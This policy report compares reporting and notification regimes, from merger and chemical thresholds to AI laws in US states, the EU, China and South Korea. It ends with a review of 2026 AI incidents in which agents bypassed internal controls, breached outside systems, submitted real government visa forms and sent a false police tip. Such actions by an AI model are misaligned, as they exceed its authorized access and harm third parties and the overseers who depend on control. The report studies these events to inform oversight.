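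Requiring prescriptions puts a heavy burden on people with colds. A study backed by the makers of over-the-counter medicines estimated that a prescription rule would cut use of pseudoephedrine products by 83%, as Pink Sheet reported. The industry had a reason to stress this burden, and manufacturers were also paying for the electronic tracking system, the main alternative to prescriptions. Still, a prescription rule would surely reduce use, which is consistent with the tiny number of people who applied for licenses in Europe. Requiring permission can make a government's records easier to interpret simply by driving most ordinary users away, but officials who only wanted to learn about the activity would count that as a failure.

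### Company mergers below the reporting threshold

American companies used to merge quietly and hope that officials would find out too late to separate them. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how Congress responded to these "midnight mergers" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to notify the government before a merger above a certain size. In 2001, that threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million.

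Mergers below the new threshold were still illegal if they harmed competition, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department could still investigate and challenge them, but the agencies no longer received a notice. Because their legal powers stayed the same, the change is an unusually good test of how much notification matters.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared deals that the change had exempted with deals that companies still had to report. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors, the kind most likely to raise prices, rose sharply among the exempt deals, and Wollmann attributes practically all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. So the notices seem to have helped officials find deals to investigate and also discouraged some deals that companies expected officials to challenge.

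The main threat to this inference is that small deals may differ from large ones. The sample includes some very large mergers, and events that affect a $10 billion company may not affect a family firm. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, raises this concern and tests whether it changes the results. Besides raising the dollar threshold, the reform removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares a buyer acquired, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. Officials may also have taken the higher threshold as a sign that Congress wanted them to leave small deals alone, in which case the missing notices explain only part of the fall in investigations.

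Truth on the Market objected in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the study didn't show that the extra mergers hurt anyone. Later research did find harm in one industry, kidney dialysis, where mergers exempt from notification escaped enforcement almost completely and lowered the quality of care, while officials policed the reported ones effectively. According to Microeconomic Insights, requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an extreme case, since patients need treatment near home and a cheap deal can leave a town with one provider.

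Companies also adjust deals to fit under the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals just below it than the pattern in neighboring deal sizes would predict. A preference for round numbers is an unlikely explanation, because the FTC updates the threshold every year. Another analysis, published by the Financial Forum, also found deals bunched just below the threshold.

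Deals just under the threshold more often included payments that depended on later results, or extra pay for the managers of the company being bought, which suggests that companies use these terms to avoid reporting. Suppose a buyer pays $48 million now and promises another $10 million if sales double. If the companies value that promise at $1 million, the deal is worth $49 million and stays below a $50 million threshold. If they value it at $4 million, the deal is worth $52 million and they have to report it. Outsiders can't tell from the published price whether a low estimate was honest, which is lawful avoidance, or dishonest, which is evasion.

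Some of these companies may only have wanted to save time and legal fees. But after such deals, the buyers and their competitors had higher profit margins, product prices and share values, as one would expect if some of the deals had reduced competition. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) examines unreported purchases of publicly traded companies, whose value is hard to manipulate. These too led to more concentrated industries, and to less spending on research. Important deals can therefore go unreported even when nobody is manipulating values to stay below the threshold.

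Officials can recover some unreported information by asking companies for it. The FTC used special orders to make large technology companies disclose deals that had been too small to report, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (2023). That worked because the FTC already knew which companies to ask.

### Splitting, bunching and moving in AI

Splitting would probably happen in AI too. Saltmarsh, the invented developer, could have one subsidiary train a model for 50 days and then pass it to another subsidiary for the other 50. Each would use about 7 × 10^25 operations, below the reporting threshold of 10^26. Regulators would miss this if they added up computing by customer, much as the pharmacy system misses smurfing. They could catch it by adding up computing by model, provided the subsidiaries had to disclose where their starting model came from. Splitting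 is also harder to hide in AI, because many outsiders know about a large training run.

Bunching is possible only when companies can slightly adjust the number in question, as they can with training compute. If Saltmarsh assumed that its chips worked at 28% of their maximum rate instead of 40%, its figure for the run would fall to 9.7 × 10^25 operations. Officials could limit this by asking for the logs, but they couldn't rely on the statistical test that exposed the mergers, because there would be too few training runs. A 40% excess would almost never arise by chance if they expected 100 deals in a size range and found 140, but if they expected five training runs and found seven, chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four.

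People can also respond by moving. The European case exaggerates this risk for AI because a buyer can cross a border for chemicals in an afternoon, while a company can't quickly relocate 40,000 chips. It also understates the risk, because a company that hasn't yet signed a lease can choose a country with lighter rules for its next training run, as the Commission worried that chemical sellers were doing.

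The failure of Europe's sales registers is a poor guide to how AI developers would behave, because large companies, unlike suicide bombers, fear a penalty next year. A regulator that receives ten notices a year can also read each one the day it arrives, which no police force could do with thousands of shop ledgers. But someone still has to be assigned to read them, as the encryption filings that sat unread in a Commerce Department inbox show.

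The merger studies are the closest match, since they concern lawful activity by companies with good lawyers. They suggest that a regulator that stops receiving notices will mostly stop investigating, even if its legal powers are unchanged. But the mergers that no longer had to be reported were small, and the public had little reason to notice them. A frontier training run at a famous company would attract attention even if the company filed no notice. The evidence therefore applies best to smaller or lesser-known developers, whose work outsiders are unlikely to report.

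## What AI laws require developers to tell governments

Officials who oversee AI are only starting to receive notices from developers. The US federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, so American developers report to states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union, China and South Korea also require filings, but for different reasons and with different size thresholds.

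The three states use nearly the same definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The table shortens these to "frontier" and "large".

| Filing | Who files | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
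|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: risk summary | Large developers | Assessing the risks of using their own models internally | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident report | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly totals only | $1 million, large developers only |
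| New York: disclosure statement | Large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Before the activity; renewed every two years | Office in the Department of Financial Services | List of filers | $1,000 a day |
| New York: risk summary | Large developers | As in California | As in California | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Same office | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
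| New York: incident report | Frontier developers | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | Same office | Yearly totals only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois: disclosure statement | Large developers | As in New York | As in New York | Before the activity; renewed every year | Emergency management agency | List of filers | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois: summaries and incidents | As in New York | As in New York | As in New York | Three months; 72 hours | Same agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | Yearly totals of incidents only | As in New York |
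| EU: model notification | Providers of general-purpose models | Model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or will | Evidence that it meets the threshold | Two weeks | European Commission | List of models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: serious incident | Providers of the models above | Death, serious harm or major disruption | Facts and corrective measures | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Same |
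| EU: high-risk database | Providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring | Putting the system on the market | Provider, purpose, status, countries | Before sale | EU database | Mostly | 3% or €15 million |
| China: algorithm and generative-AI filings | Providers of public services that can sway opinion | Offering the service | Algorithm type, self-assessment, security assessment | 10 working days after launch for algorithms; before launch, in practice, for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration | List of filers | 100,000 yuan; suspension |
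| South Korea: safety results | AI businesses | System above 10^26 FLOP that meets other risk criteria | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Set by ministry rules | Ministry of Science and ICT | No | 30 million won for defying a corrective order |

No standard state filing requires a company to report how much compute it used, or where and when it trained a model. Saltmarsh, the hypothetical developer, will have to tell New York who owns it, but not that it rents 40,000 chips in Texas.

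### Who counts as a large developer

The repealed 2023 federal order also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), it set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. The state laws have no such lower threshold, and they define frontier models as general-purpose, so they don't cover a specialized biology model, however large.

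The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run together with compute from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This should stop Saltmarsh from staying under the threshold by having one subsidiary start a model and another finish it. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company that downloads a stranger's model and trains it further must count the stranger's compute. Because no form includes a compute figure, officials would need another source to notice that a company had misjudged its total.

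The revenue test has a bigger gap. A start-up that raises billions from investors but sells nothing could train the largest model in the world without filing a disclosure statement. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short description of the model when releasing it. But the penalties in the New York act and the Illinois bill apply only to large developers, so neither states a fine for a start-up that fails to report.

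New York's definition covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can qualify on the first day of training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, leaves those words out. A company in Illinois might argue that it has no frontier model until its training run passes 10^26 operations, which could be weeks after training starts.

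### Section 1428: a license or a registration?

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Section 1428 of the rewritten act resembles a licensing law. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. Large developers must also pay their share of the cost of running the office that receives the statements.

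Section 1428 sets no safety standard or review period, and it gives the office no stated power to approve, deny, suspend or revoke anything. A company complies by filing a complete and truthful statement and paying its bill. The section is therefore a registration requirement, though an unusually strict one, because operating without registering is unlawful.

The office has some room to make registration difficult, because it designs the form and a statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Officials could presumably send back an incomplete statement and treat the company as unregistered until it fixed the gaps. If they rejected a complete statement because they disliked the company's safety practices, the company could argue that the legislature never gave them that power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down statewide smoking rules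 on similar grounds, because the health officials who wrote them had made policy decisions that belonged to the legislature.

The statement has to give:

- the developer's name and every name it does business under
- its main address and each office in New York
- its owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. Federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company to identify themselves, so the difference matters less than it seems.

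A developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or any of the information changes materially. The register should therefore stay reasonably current on ownership, but it won't show how many models a company has trained since it last filed.

The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which the office can impose only after notice and a hearing. A developer that ignored the section for all of 2027 would owe $365,000, or about 0.07% of the minimum revenue for a "large" company. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the act as also letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a missing disclosure statement. Section 1428 does not let the office shut a model down. The attorney general might be able to ask a court to enforce the ban under Executive Law 63(12), a general New York statute against repeated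 illegality in business. That route would be slow and uncertain, but the wording offers nothing closer to a stop order.

Filing is still likely to be cheaper. The statement reveals little that could hurt a large developer, and the office must publish a list of companies that have filed, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is missing. The fee may also give developers a reason to point out competitors that haven't registered. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, and a sixth filer would cut that to about $833,000. A competitor that hadn't registered would owe the unpaid fees on top of the fine, so it would save nothing by not filing.

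A private company might worry more about revealing its investors. The act exempts incident reports and risk summaries from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. The published list must leave out the contact details, but the section doesn't specify whether it can include the owners.

The section could become much more informative without a new statute. Section 1429 lets the office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Officials could use it to ask developers about their planned training runs, compute and data center locations. The legislature's findings support such a rule because they include giving the government "timely and accurate information", though a developer might object that these details go beyond the purpose of the act. Until the office writes such a rule, it will have a list of companies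 but very little information about their work.

Illinois's version of section 1428 is almost identical, with yearly renewal and the same daily fine. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The disclosure duty takes effect in January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor take effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has no equivalent.

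### Which incidents developers must report

New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
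3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth covers a near miss. If thieves copied Saltmarsh's weights but nobody had been hurt yet, the company would not have to tell either state, even though the theft could be the most important thing officials learned that year. The narrow wording should prevent the excessive defensive reporting that Takáts described in banking. But it seems too narrow, since thefts of frontier models are rare and take little judgment to recognize.

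Deadlines for reporting incidents differ by state, but all of them start only once the developer notices something. California allows 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify the police or another suitable authority much sooner, within 24 hours in New York and Illinois.

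The reports are short. New York asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer may amend its report as it learns more but doesn't have to. The office can issue a rule requiring follow-up information, which would probably improve accuracy more than a shorter deadline would.

According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), members of the public can also report incidents, through the same new channel that companies use. These reports give officials a source of information that doesn't depend on the developer, although outsiders will rarely see what a model does inside a company.

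### Risk summaries and audits

Large developers must also send the states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the only regular state filing that covers unreleased models. A developer might use such a model for months to write code or run experiments, and officials would otherwise not learn about it until its release.

Companies have some control over how often they send the summaries. The default is every three months, but California's law lets a developer specify another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the change. Another weakness is that the requirement covers summaries of "any" assessments, so a company that carries out few has little to report.

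All three states make large developers publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York lets companies black out trade secrets and security details but makes them keep the full version for five years. That rule covers only published documents, so it does not require a company to preserve the logs behind an incident report, which is the gap LaRoche identified.

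Illinois goes furthest in requiring independent checks on compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its pay can't depend on the result. However, the Senate's text limits the audit to the section on frameworks, published model reports and risk summaries. The duties to report incidents and file a disclosure statement are in other sections, so an auditor could pass a company without looking for unreported incidents. The auditor would still see how the company says it identifies incidents, since the framework has to cover that.

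California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but New York's act does not. In Illinois, staff who handle safety incidents can report to the state agency, the attorney general or federal authorities. When only a few people know about an event, these protections may raise the chance of discovery more than any audit would.

### Three states and a possible federal standard

A developer could have to report one serious incident to California, New York and two Illinois offices. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws together set a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The offices might still fail to combine the reports they receive, much as Texas held an inventory for West Fertilizer that never reached the federal chemical program.

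New York's AI office may share reports with other governmental entities, and those copies stay exempt from disclosure under the state's freedom of information law. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This is practical partly because New York put the office inside a financial regulator.

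A federal standard could reduce the information states receive. The California and New York laws both let officials accept compliance with a suitable federal rule or guidance document in place of state incident reporting. A developer that used this option in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it, but in California it would not have to report to the Office of Emergency Services.

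In December 2025, President Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the order led to legislation being rolled back or narrowed in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in the three states with frontier AI laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would write much of those three states' system into federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

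### The European Union's earlier notice

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training begins.

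The provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to continue. It can argue that its model isn't risky despite its size, and the Commission can reject that argument, but the result affects only which duties apply. Under powers separate from the notice, the Commission can later demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

The main gap is that these duties apply only to models that companies place on the EU market. A developer that trains a model in Texas and uses it only for its own research there has no clear duty to notify the European Commission.

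Providers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Stolen weights count as a breach, so under the code Saltmarsh would have to report a theft that it would not have to report to New York. Companies that sign the code also give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each model around the time of release. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

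The European Commission's fines can be much larger than New York's. A 3% fine on a company with revenue of $600 million would be $18 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

The EU's public database covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for uses such as hiring, credit and education, and it lists products instead of training runs. Even a provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules has to register it, which gives officials a chance to question that decision. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but EU governments and the Parliament kept it in the changes they negotiated in 2026. They also postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database is unlikely to contain much before then.

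### China and South Korea

Since 2022, China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilize people to file with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Companies describe the type of algorithm and submit a self-assessment. The regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing or explain what is missing, and it publishes the names of those it accepts.

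China's rules on generative AI added a security assessment in 2023. The assessment is formally a filing, but it works much like a license because regulators examine the model's answers and companies generally wait for clearance before launching to the public. New York's section 1428, by contrast, is worded as a license but works as a registration. The Chinese system probably gives officials a good view of public chatbots. They would learn little from it about a large model that a company trained only for internal use, because the amount of compute used in training does not trigger the duty to file.

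In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China may be moving from reports to licenses, the reverse of the change in American encryption policy. The interim registrations should let the ministry see who is exporting what before it has to decide on any licenses.

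South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If a system is trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and meets further risk criteria, its developer must assess and reduce its risks and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative and report the appointment. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so a multinational might comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

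### Two developers compared

Suppose Saltmarsh had revenue of $600 million in 2026 and now plans to train a larger model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Dunlin, another invented company, had revenue of $300 million and plans to train a model using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both companies settle their plans on 1 February 2027, train their models in Texas for 100 days from 1 March, and launch them on 1 September in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea. Neither company has staff in New York or Illinois.

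| When | What Saltmarsh files | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 February 2027 | Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| Before launch on 1 September | Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois |
| Every three months, by default | Summaries of internal risk assessments | California, New York and Illinois |
| Within 72 hours of recognizing a critical incident | Incident report | New York and Illinois |
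| Within 15 days of discovering one | Incident report | California |
| On the ministry's schedule | Risk-management results, if the system meets the other criteria | South Korea |

Saltmarsh must also publish its safety framework and a report on the new model and, from 2028, hire an auditor under Illinois law. If some of its engineers worked on the model in Manhattan, its New York statement would be due before training started on 1 March instead of before launch. A company could lawfully delay its entry in the register by keeping that work out of New York.

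Dunlin files only the notice to the European Commission, also by 15 February. Its model is too small to be covered by the three state laws or South Korea's safety duty. The Commission would therefore know about both companies before either began training. New York would first hear from Saltmarsh six months after the run began and would never hear from Dunlin.

Dunlin could still become a frontier developer after the launch if it used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26. It would then have to publish a basic report on the modified model and report critical incidents to the states. A California Legislature analysis describes this basic report as a higher-level summary for developers that reach only the compute threshold. Dunlin would have to file a disclosure statement only if its revenue also passed $500 million, starting the following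 January.

### Reporting as a way to gather evidence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly puts collecting information ahead of setting safety standards. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies check their claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. The report treats the bill as a way out of this dilemma because it generates evidence for later laws.

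The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three state laws and reaches a similar view, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This support is notable because the think tank usually favors free markets over regulation.

The case is persuasive for the "trust" half. Published frameworks let officials compare how companies define a dangerous capability and hold each company to what it published. The statutes are much weaker on the "verify" half. California doesn't require an annual audit, and neither California nor New York requires developers to report basic facts, such as compute and training dates, that an official could compare with chip sales or power use. Coglianese and colleagues found that firms seldom volunteer more than regulators ask for, and these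 forms require little information.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that the system is unfinished. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also identifies choices officials still have to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. One of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the report draws on people who are close to the law's operation, but some of their employers have a stake in the law.

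The evidence may also be hard to share. Each state's annual incident report must be anonymized and aggregated. Because there are so few developers, even a one-line description of an unusual incident could identify the company, so officials may have to leave out the details that other governments and researchers would find most useful.

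## What governments have learned from AI reporting so far

The US government has twice told AI developers to report to it. The first demand came in a 2023 executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel answers. The order produced one known round of confidential filings before President Trump revoked it. The Trump administration demanded reports in October 2026, in a statement to journalists that named no penalty. This followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into other organizations' computers. News of the break-ins came mostly from the companies, the victims and outside researchers.

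### The 2023 order and its unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects the encryption filings, sent out a mandatory survey. It went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning the kind of model the order covered. That September the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to send a notice every quarter if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

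- training a model in a run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster that could in theory do more than 10^20 operations a second, with very fast connections between its machines

Saltmarsh, the invented developer, has 40,000 chips that can together do about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, less than half the cluster threshold. But its planned run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have required a notice. If it decided in early January to start training on 1 June, it would have emailed the bureau by 15 January. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order, such as security and red-teaming. Saltmarsh would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. Officials could have had most of the details by March, well before the run began. They would have learned of sudden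 decisions later. If Saltmarsh decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May, the first notice would have been due on 15 July, 11 weeks into the run.

The proposal addressed several problems that other reporting systems have had. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without this rule, a company could have counted the step as one operation, reported Saltmarsh's run as 7 × 10^25, and stayed under the threshold. A company that had filed once would also have had to email officials in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. Like nil declarations in chemical weapons law, this requirement would have helped officials notice when a company failed to report.

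Developers and data center owners, which are often different companies, would both have filed reports. If an owner reported a huge cluster and no developer reported a training run there, an official would have had a reason to ask about it. But the 10^26 threshold applied to a "training run", so a company might have argued that two runs of 7 × 10^25 on the same model didn't count. New York's law later closed that gap by adding the runs together.

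The companies' answers to the bureau are confidential under the Defense Production Act, and there is little public evidence of what officials learned. Eight months after the survey, the bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. That range doesn't show that the survey had established whether any company exceeded them, though the bureau may have been protecting the companies' answers, since an exact count of such a small group could reveal something about its members. The survey also had the same weakness as inspections at declared chemical sites, because the bureau could send it only to companies it already knew about.

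The paperwork would have been modest. The bureau expected all the new filings together to take 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. By comparison, it had estimated 8,090 hours for encryption exporters in 2009.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule. Twenty months later, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behavior before it caused concrete harm. A bill in Congress would create such a requirement.

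### The Hugging Face breach in California and Europe

In July 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. California's incident reporting law had been in force since January, but state officials said the breach didn't meet the law's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI. The state's definition of an incident mostly requires death or injury, and the agents had caused neither.

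OpenAI notified the European Union of the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also doubt whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding.

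The vague European duty therefore worked better than California's clearer and narrower one. It prompted a filing, and an official who found it inadequate could ask for more. It is uncertain how much the filing added to what OpenAI had announced, but officials can learn more from the investigation.

Another developer might conclude from this that it should send the AI Office only what it is required to send. In the reporting inequality, an investigation is part of s, the harm to the developer from what follows disclosure. Staying silent would have helped OpenAI little here because the breach was public anyway, but the temptation will be much stronger when only the developer knows what happened.

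OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. GovAI says that voluntary investigations like this one have produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to share what they learn with each other.

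### Who found out late

Other disclosures in 2026 were slower.

| Incident | Who learned late | How they learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Australian government | Email to a general public inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | The public | Google's response to a newspaper's questions | Nearly two months |
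| An Anthropic test model submits 20 visa applications | US State Department | Direct contact from Anthropic | More than four months after the first application |
| An Anthropic test model sends a false murder tip | Philadelphia police | Direct contact from Anthropic | About two months after the tip |

OpenAI later apologized to Australia and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The owner of a breached system usually needs to know about the breach before anyone can fully explain it, though a company may understandably hesitate to give an early account that could be wrong. A two-line warning on the first day would have been more useful to Australia than a polished report a month later. A published address for AI incidents might also have helped, though a company of OpenAI's size could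 surely have found someone to contact without one.

Google told the public about the Gemini hacks only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An outside lab was running the test. Such a lab may see an incident before the developer does, but the state laws require the developer, not the lab, to report it to the government.

Hoefer explains that, in the visa application incidents, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had processed none of the applications,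 and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

A reporting deadline would have helped Australia much more than it would have helped the State Department. If either had applied, California's 15-day limit would have cut Australia's wait roughly in half, and New York's 72-hour limit would have cut it by about 90%. But most of the delay over the visa forms, like the delay over the Philadelphia tip, came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so even a 72-hour limit would have saved no more than a week or two. The department had the 20 forms in its own files all that time but apparently didn't know that a machine had sent them.

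Older American disclosure laws did little to fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella list the main ones. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, and an incident involving 20 incomplete visa forms is unlikely to matter to investors.

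According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state AI laws. American officials therefore learned about these events because companies chose to tell them or somebody else did. Merken and Scarcella add that outside researchers have identified further incidents that allegedly involved agents linked to OpenAI. If those allegations are right, the companies' announcements omit an unknown number of incidents.

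### GovAI's diagnosis

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. It argued that several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI thought this suggested important gaps in the reporting systems.

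Its broadest proposal is to require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The visa applications and the Gemini hacks both happened during tests. A rule that covers only models already on sale would miss most of what went wrong in 2026.

Companies could send more reports than officials can read. Suppose Saltmarsh's agents carry out a million tasks a month, and an agent tries to get around a control in one of every 10,000. That is 100 near misses a month, or 6,000 a year from five similar companies. An office with enough staff to read 500 reports would be in the same position as Takáts's investigators. A sensible compromise would be for companies to submit a monthly count of minor events and a full report on the few that came close to causing serious harm. Companies would still have to decide which events were minor, but officials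 could compare the counts and question any company whose count looked strangely low.

GovAI also wants more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to tell whose AI agent did something. This could improve coverage more than a stricter duty on developers would. The victim of a break-in can report it without the developer's cooperation. If the victim can also say whose agent it was, a regulator can compare a list of victims' reports with the developers' own reports. Homeland Security found about 1,000 missing chemical facilities by comparing lists.

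The brief also recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- rules on which data developers must preserve
- plans to fix failures, with officials checking that companies carry them out and that other developers hear the lessons
- trials of safe harbor arrangements, to encourage companies to report early and candidly

Preserving data is probably the cheapest of these, and investigations depend on it. A regulator that learns of an incident four months late can still reconstruct it if the company kept its logs.

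### From an accord to a demand

The White House took up incident reporting in late September, when Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He also signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed to controls and audits of their systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

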